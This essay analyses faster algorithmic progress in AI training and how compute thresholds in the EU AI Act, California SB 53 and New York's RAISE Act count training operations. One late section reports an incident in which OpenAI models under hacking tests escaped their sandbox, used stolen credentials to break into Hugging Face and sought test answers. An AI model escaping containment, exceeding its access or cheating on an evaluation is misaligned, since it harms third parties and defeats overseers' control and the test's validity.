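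As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the score is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

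*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the 13 published models, excluding one unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since given a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

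A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean sevenfold faster algorithmic progress. Loss falls towards a floor, and nobody outside OpenAI knows where the floor is for this text. Under DeepMind's formula, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks roughly as compute to the power −0.15. Suppose a developer starts at 0.90 and gains 0.156 in a year:

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute needed |
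|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6× |
| 0.4 | 12× |
| 0.5 | 27× |

Those factors combine larger training runs with better algorithms. If the floor is 0.4, algorithmic efficiency rose twelvefold if OpenAI's training compute stayed flat over the year, but only threefold, the old historical rate, if compute quadrupled. Raschka wished for the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis, which would largely show how much of the gain came from better algorithms.

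The break needs an explanation because steady growth in effective compute should lower the loss by a little less each year.

### Four readings of the break

Better algorithms are the most direct explanation, and the one with the largest consequences for compute-based rules. A METR employee, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Pachocki is more cautious about the progress so far. He writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he does not count the gains of 2026 among those advances.

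Another possibility is that OpenAI resumed scaling. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, did better, and OpenAI did not match it until GPT-5.5. A straight line through those years therefore hides an early drop in loss, a long flat stretch, and one expensive exception, GPT-4.5. After such a stretch, any return to larger training runs in 2026 would look like a sharp break, even if the pace of algorithmic research had not changed.

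On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, combines this with a third idea, that several years of research arrived together. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. About five or six months then passed before GPT-6.2, long enough for one or more large runs of three to four months each. OpenAI would have fixed its training problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, without asserting that it happened.

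The fourth reading is that the measurement is misleading. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart understates progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That would help to explain the flat stretch, but not the fall in 2026, unless the tokenizer changed again. The test text is also all code. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the things developers tune, and a larger share could lower this loss without improving the model equally at anything else.

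Figures from a second company make a pure artifact less likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test texts, so the slopes are not directly comparable. Still, Anthropic's loss had not stalled and shows the smaller break, as gw's account predicts. Of the four explanations, gw's best explains the timing, but it leaves open how much of the rebound came from research and how much from extra compute.

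### Why the capability indices show no break

If base models suddenly began improving several times faster, we might expect benchmark scores to have sped up too. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a break at that time. METR used the MCI in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Three METR researchers offered an explanation in a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from using more output tokens to reason before answering. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so progress in either ability raises the score, while log-perplexity measures only text prediction. METR hypothesizes that the balance between the two abilities has differed over time in OpenAI's models. The note's format receives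 less review than METR's reports.

There is good evidence that the second ability can improve alone. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the gap is 0.74 units, or about 16 months of progress at the frontier. Kaplan also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss.

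This explains 2024 and 2025 well, when scores rose and OpenAI's loss hardly moved. It fits 2026 less well. For the total to keep rising at the same rate while base models improved much faster, gains from longer reasoning must have slowed by roughly the same amount at roughly the same time. That could have happened if, for instance, OpenAI moved staff and computing capacity back to pretraining, but the note's hypothesis alone does not predict it. Lower loss on OpenAI's code may also raise benchmark scores by less than the earlier trend implied.

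Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, in three of four measures. The exception is based on the WeirdML V2 test, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

### Research assisted by AI

These rates all describe periods when people did most of the research. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal benchmark results, training compute and staffing. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

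METR estimates that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

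*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The weakest part of the argument is the attribution to AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) notes that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause, while Anthropic's models did not speed up. Each company has had one doubling, so Anthropic's could be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year after OpenAI's. If so, it reflects a one-time change in training method and gives no reason to expect another doubling.

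Suppose METR is right, though. Progress comes from more training compute and from everything else, and if the total doubles while compute grows as before, everything else has to more than double. Take the historical growth in training compute of about 4 times a year and the old efficiency gain of 3, which together raise effective compute 12-fold a year. If capability rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace means growth of 12², or 144-fold. Compute still supplies a factor of 4:

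| Pace of progress | Growth in effective compute per year | Share due to everything except compute |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 12× | 3× |
| 1.3 times as fast | 25× | 6× |
| 1.4 times as fast | 32× | 8× |
| Twice as fast | 144× | 36× |
| 3 times as fast | 1,728× | 432× |

The last column shows that METR's interval, which looks fairly narrow as a multiple of past progress, covers yearly efficiency gains from single digits to several hundred. It is not a forecast of training costs, because it counts reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as if they were savings in training compute, and its higher figures extrapolate the assumed relationship well beyond any data.

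Whether the pace keeps rising depends on what limits research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson's more cautious *Updates from METR report* (2026) notes that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without extra chips. Progress could still hit a ceiling at several times the present pace, because researchers need compute to test ideas and some ideas show their value only in larger runs. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

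Work on training data may be the easiest to speed up. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, observes that automated researchers could find many of the kinds of data improvements made in the past by trial and error, training a model on each version of the data and comparing the results. Data improvements accounted for the larger share of the gains in Patel and Han's experiments, so faster trial and error could matter even if AI systems contribute no deep new ideas.

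### The estimates compared

| Estimate | Result | What it holds fixed | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression over published models, 2024 | About 3× a year (1.8 to 5.3) | Loss on standard texts, with the same saving assumed at every scale | A long-run average for pretraining up to 2023 |
| Retraining of old recipes by Patel and Han | At most about 1.9× a year | A budget of up to 10^19 operations and ten fairly easy tests | The gain from public methods and data in small models |
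| Capability index of Ho and colleagues | Frontier up 0.55 units a year, with efficiency gains somewhat above earlier estimates | A single capability score | Comparisons of overall progress, including gains after pretraining |
| Catch-up calculation | 16× to 60× a year | A benchmark score that some model has already reached | How soon followers can match an existing model, but not how fast the leaders advance |
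| OpenAI's losses, as fitted by Cotra and Denain | A fall of 0.022 a year, then 0.156 | One sample of OpenAI's code | Faster improvement in base models, but no efficiency rate without figures for training compute |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | About 2× the earlier pace (1.3 to 3) | Well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Faster progress at one company, with AI as a probable but unproven cause |

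## How training-compute thresholds are written and counted

Each law that relies on training compute sets a number of operations that stays fixed until an official or a legislature changes it. None of these laws includes an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. The main ones are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
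|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | more than 10^25 floating-point operations | more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | same as California |
| Effect of crossing it | presumption of "systemic risk", which the developer can contest | the model is a "frontier model" | same as California |
| Revenue test | none | heavier duties above $500 million a year | same as California |
| Start | duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
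| Who can change the number | European Commission | state legislature | state legislature |

### The European presumption

Under the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities (*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act). The Commission explains in its 2025 guidelines that the level that counts as "most advanced" will rise as models improve. The compute threshold does not rise with it, so over time more models will exceed the threshold without being among the most advanced.

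The Act lets developers of such models contest the presumption. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. With the notification, the developer can argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk, using actual or forecast benchmark results. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The developer can't rely on safeguards to make this argument, because the Commission holds that a capable model still has systemic risk even with good safeguards. The duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, they end when it informs the developer.

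The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission could designate the efficient model in the first section, which used only 7.8 × 10^24 operations to match an older model. But its developer would have no systemic-risk duties until the Commission had noticed the model, assessed it and announced a decision.

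High-impact capabilities are in principle enough to put a model in the category, whatever its compute. But according to the guidelines, until the Commission adopts benchmarks or other indicators, developers are only required to notify it when a model meets the compute thresholds.

### The American figure of 10^26

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's revoked executive order of 2023. The order expressed the threshold in "integer or floating-point operations" and set a lower figure of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions and began updating them regularly. The states kept the 10^26 figure and the wording.

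The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained a frontier model or started to train one. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize its risk assessments. A start-up with revenue below that threshold is exempt from these additional duties, even if it spends investors' money on a very large training run.

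California's law has no counterpart to the EU's rebuttal or designation. It covers a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not one trained with 9 × 10^25, even if the second is more capable. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

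The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as the legislature passed it in 2025 and before it was amended, counted a model as a frontier model only if its computing had also cost more than $100 million. At the first section's rental price, 10^26 operations cost about $126 million, so this condition would have excluded few models at first. It would have excluded more as computing became cheaper, even if the models were just as capable.

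A 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act removed the cost condition. It also replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The two states now define a frontier model in nearly the same words, but New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

### What developers have to count

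Neither state law includes a formula for counting training compute. The Commission gives the fullest official method in an annex to its guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

A developer first estimates the compute used in the main training run with either formula from the first section (based on parameters and tokens, or on hardware and running time), then adds any other computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. It reports the total to two significant figures, explains its method, and keeps tracking the model's compute after release. Any method is acceptable if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

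| Computation | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning | counted | counted |
| Reinforcement learning | counted under the general rule, though not named | counted by name |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | counted | not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | not counted | not mentioned |
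| Training a teacher model for distillation | not counted | not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | not counted | not mentioned |
| Testing the finished model | not counted | not mentioned |
| Research experiments that only taught the staff something | not counted | not mentioned |

Reinforcement learning is the most important item that the EU annex does not name. In it, the model writes trial answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. The compute for the adjustments clearly counts, because the guidelines include all computation that directly contributes to updating parameters. The compute for the trial answers should count too, because they contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble private synthetic data. A developer that generates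 100 samples of such data and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

### A worked example

Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and 36% of the American one. An error of 30% in either direction gives a range of 2.5 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25, which is still above the EU threshold and below the American one. An error of that size could change whether a model crosses the EU threshold only if the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25.

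Now suppose the developer uses the model to write 2 trillion tokens of private training text, keeps the best 0.5 trillion, and trains on them. It then runs reinforcement learning on 5 trillion tokens of trial answers. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Main training run, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Writing 2 trillion tokens of synthetic text | 1.6 × 10^24 |
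| Training on the half trillion it keeps | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Writing 5 trillion tokens of trial answers | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Training on those answers | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Total | 5.5 × 10^25 |

The later steps add about half as many operations as the main run. Under the state laws, the developer could argue for excluding the 1.6 × 10^24 operations spent on writing synthetic text, since the statutes mention only the original run and later modifications. Excluding them would not change the outcome. For the model to count as a frontier model in California, the work after the main run would have to take 6.4 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice as many as the main run.

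The formula with the factor of 6 applies to dense models. The guidelines' more general formula multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass. The count for a mixture-of-experts model should therefore use only its active parameters. If only 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active for each token, the main run would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations and fall below the EU threshold.

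The hardware formula can give a higher total for the same run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass increases the computation from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token, so a count based on the chips' activity would be 4.8 × 10^25 operations instead of 3.6 × 10^25. The guidelines let developers leave this repeated work out of the count.

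### Does a 4-bit operation count the same?

Under the EU guidelines, developers should count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". The Act's definition of a floating-point operation, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, supports this because it covers any mathematical operation involving floating-point numbers and sets no minimum number of bits. The state laws do not mention precision, so they are most naturally read as counting a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

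The rules are less clear for integer formats. California and New York explicitly count integer operations, while the EU's definition covers only operations involving floating-point numbers. A company that trained its model in 8-bit integers could argue that most of its operations do not count toward the EU threshold. The guidelines do not address this argument, but it matters little in practice while large training runs use floating-point formats.

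Like faster chips, a shorter number format doesn't change the count for a given run, and the developer finishes sooner. If the developer instead keeps the same chips running for the full time, the speedup calculated earlier for a mostly 4-bit run on a GB200 (2.76 before rounding) brings the example's main run to 9.9 × 10^25, just short of the American threshold. Adding the later steps from the example would take it over. The count isn't reduced to reflect the slightly higher loss of a model trained in 4 bits.

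The hardware formula is easy to misapply when a run mixes number formats. A GB200 peaks at about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 10,000 trillion 4-bit ones. If a developer measures utilization against the 4-bit peak but enters the 16-bit peak in the formula, the total will be a quarter of the correct figure. The guidelines explain how to average the peak speeds of different chips, but not of different formats on the same chip. For a mixed run, counting parameters and tokens is simpler and less prone to error.

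### Distilled and modified models

When one model is distilled into another, the EU does not count the largest part of the compute, which is used to train the teacher. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model is the teacher for a 30-billion-parameter student trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, and running the teacher once on every token to supply its probabilities adds 8 × 10^24. Under the general rule, the developer should count both, for a total of 9.8 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. The 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher do not count. If the student learned from teacher outputs that were already public, only the 1.8 × 10^24 operations for its own training would count.

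A company that distills its own model may still face the full duties. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, but it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The guidelines do not settle whether the distilled model is a later version of the original, and so inherits its status, or a new model with its own, much smaller compute count.

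New York's original bill would have covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. At the first section's rental price, $5 million buys about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of the main threshold. The 2026 amendment dropped this rule, so a distilled model is now covered only if its own training reaches 10^26 operations.

In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For the 3.6 × 10^25 run, the limit is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today.

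This rule leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so normally neither company has to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the modified model. If the second company adds 4 × 10^24 instead, it becomes the provider of a model with 1.3 × 10^25 operations, because the guidelines include the computation behind any existing weights that a developer builds on.

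The state laws also count the original training run toward a modified model's total. But they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. So on the most natural reading, a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is not covered.

### Who can change the numbers

The Commission has the strongest power to update the threshold. Under Article 51, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when technical developments, such as better algorithms or hardware, make this necessary. The Commission adopts delegated acts itself, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block them. The article does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. The Commission can also add benchmarks or other indicators.

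The Commission has so far left the threshold unchanged. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year. The note ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower, although the Commission would need those criteria to rely less on compute.

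Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the AI Act in July, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to Article 51, so enforcement began in August with the original threshold. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

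In California, officials can only recommend changes to the definitions of frontier models and their developers. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, on whether to update them. The department has to consider whether a developer could tell before training that a new definition would cover it, and whether outsiders could verify this. Both considerations favor compute over tests of capability.

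New York's law requires a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to publish a report each year from 2028 with any updates it recommends. The office can also make rules to implement the law, and could probably use them to specify how developers should count operations. But the 10^26 figure is in the statute, so changing it would take another act of the legislature.

More laws may soon use the same definition. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a draft federal bill largely follows the states' definition of a frontier model, and an Illinois bill with similar requirements was awaiting the governor's signature.

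## What falling compute requirements do to a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold becomes less accurate in two opposite ways. Developers train larger models every year, so more ordinary models cross it. Better algorithms cut the compute that a given capability requires, so a model with dangerous abilities can end up below the threshold.

The EU threshold is 10^25 operations. Suppose the largest training run of 2024 used 5 × 10^25, and that each year the compute used in the largest run grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold, the historical rates used earlier.

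| Year | Largest run | Largest run relative to the threshold | Operations needed in 2024 to match a model at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 × 10^25 | 5× | 1 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 2 × 10^26 | 20× | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2026 | 8 × 10^26 | 80× | 9 × 10^25 |
| 2027 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 320× | 2.7 × 10^26 |

By 2026 in this example, a model at the threshold uses only one-eightieth of the compute of the largest training run, so it is far behind the frontier, but it is more capable than the best model of 2024. Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on which risks concern them. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as the frontier moves. If the concern is a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the threshold has to come down as it takes less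 compute to achieve, because that ability stays just as dangerous after the frontier has moved on.

### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a capability takes R operations to train today, and better algorithms divide that requirement by g every year. After t years it takes R / g^t operations. Setting this equal to the threshold T gives the time until the capability falls below it:

t = ln(R/T) / ln(g)

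The values of g in this table come from the estimates discussed earlier. They range from about 3 a year for long-run progress in pretraining to between 16 and 60 a year for catching up with an existing model.

| Operations needed today | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the threshold | 1.0 years | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

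The catch-up rates fit this question better than the figure of 3, because a regulator who has seen a dangerous capability in one model wants to know when other developers can reproduce it. But benchmark scores can rise faster than real skills, so a g between 3 and 16 seems a reasonable guess for a dangerous skill. At that rate, a tenfold margin would last between ten months and two years. It may run out sooner if g is rising, as the sevenfold faster fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain measured might suggest.

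The formula also shows how much time a government gains by lowering its threshold. A cut from 10^26 to 10^25 multiplies R/T by ten, which adds 2.1 years at g = 3, ten months at g = 16 and under seven months at g = 60. The gain happens only once, so to keep covering the same capability, the government would have to divide the threshold by g every year.

Legislatures can take years to revise a threshold. California's 10^26 threshold took effect in January 2026. If the legislature acted in 2027 on the first annual review of the definition, a new number might apply from January 2028. In those two years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 9-fold if it fell by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), and 256-fold if it fell by a factor of 16 each year (g = 16).

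### Wider access and a higher frontier

Efficiency gains help large developers as well as small ones. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of these gains. The "access effect" is the growth in the number of developers who can train a model to a given level of performance. The "performance effect" is the improvement in what each developer can achieve with its existing resources.

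Suppose one company has enough compute for a training run of 10^27 operations and another has enough for 10^25, and a new method makes training ten times as efficient. The smaller company can now train a model that used to take 10^26 operations, a capability that already existed. The larger one can train a model that would have taken 10^28, which nobody has built before. The larger company still has 100 times as much compute as the smaller one.

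Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the biggest spenders will tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that others will follow. This gives governments some warning, so they can require the leaders to test their models and share what they find, then use the time before the capability spreads to build defenses. In the example, if the smaller company's compute stays the same, that interval is 4.2 years at g = 3 and 1.7 years at g = 16. If its compute also grows fourfold a year, the interval shrinks to 1.9 years and 1.1 years.

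Pilz, Heim and Brown include both cheaper hardware and better algorithms in compute efficiency, but only better algorithms let a newcomer match the leader with fewer operations. A threshold can therefore miss newcomers who gained access through better algorithms, while still covering those who gained it through cheaper chips.

Their argument supports using a threshold to monitor the leading developers, but gives much less support for using one to track a capability as it spreads. It also assumes that whoever uses the most compute has the most capable model, which may not be true if one company's private algorithms are several times better than another's.

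### How many models cross each line

No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when President Biden's executive order introduced that figure in 2023. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass it, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. The article cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

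*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) separately forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. It also finds that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, so most of the growth in the other counts comes from keeping the threshold fixed.

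The number of models above the EU threshold has roughly followed the forecasts. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and Bertuzzi's April 2026 report that tens more are to come is consistent with a total above 100 in 2028.

The count above 10^26 is much harder to check. Leading developers mostly keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it from prices, hardware and benchmark scores. In December 2026 one of those developers announced that outside estimates had been too high.

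### Anthropic's disclosure

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted the announcement on X on 4 December 2026. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) gives the fullest summary. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. The models below 10^26 include, in McCandlish's words, "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities".

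McCandlish concluded from this that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than people had expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. Progress could speed up further as AI takes over more algorithms research, even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish still considered compute essential to AI development, but concluded that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

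The figure seems to cover all of training. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the other work after pretraining. California's definition counts that work too, so if the figure had covered only pretraining, the models could still have crossed the legal threshold.

McCandlish did not name the models or give exact numbers. "Most" allows for exceptions, and the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that these may well include Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov guesses that several versions of Claude Opus, the next size down, were below 10^26. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26, so even a careful outside estimate was probably at least three times too high.

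Distillation could also make the models look more efficient than they are. Nesov speculates that one Opus model may have learned partly from the larger Mythos. If so, Mythos's training compute contributed to the Opus model but isn't counted in its total. The Opus model would still fall below the threshold, but another developer would need a similar teacher model to reproduce it with under 10^26 operations.

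Even with these gaps, the disclosure is the best evidence so far on how a fixed threshold performs. Earlier evidence that 10^26 was too high came from outside estimates, small experiments or comparisons between old and new models. In the disclosure, a developer with full knowledge of its own training runs reported that frontier models of their time were below the threshold.

In California, a model below 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model", so Anthropic does not have to publish the report that the state requires with each new frontier model. But if even one Anthropic model exceeded 10^26, the law still covers the company as a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. A developer that kept all its models below the threshold would not be covered at all.

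The disclosure may matter more for proposals to monitor or pause AI development internationally. backslashN calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. By the first section's arithmetic, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s. After a year of algorithmic progress, matching the resulting model in the same time would take about 11,000 H100s at g = 3 or 2,000 at g = 16. Another commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier than assumed in Plan A and that a pause could not last as long.

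Nesov replies that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods developed in 2026 are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. Both the training compute and the efficiency gain are guesses. If they are right, the compute needed to match the model would fall exactly to the American threshold in its first year, and any further efficiency gain would bring it below.

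### The Hugging Face incident

According to IT之家's summary, McCandlish also argued that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident at Hugging Face outside regulation. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a widely used repository of AI models and data, detected and stopped an intrusion that had involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

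KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

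According to KQED, California's law did not apply because the state requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Neither reason involves compute. KQED's explanation fits the state's own account, reported by Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

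McCandlish could still be partly right. If the models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the law would have failed to cover them for that reason as well, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI's training compute is not public. Even so, a threshold of 10^25 would not have made this incident reportable, so the incident is good evidence for broadening the definition of an incident but weak evidence for lowering the threshold.

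### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a capability. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also weaken the link between compute and capability, because they let models with nearly the same pretraining differ greatly in what they can do, as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the industry's best score on Epoch's capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning took off.

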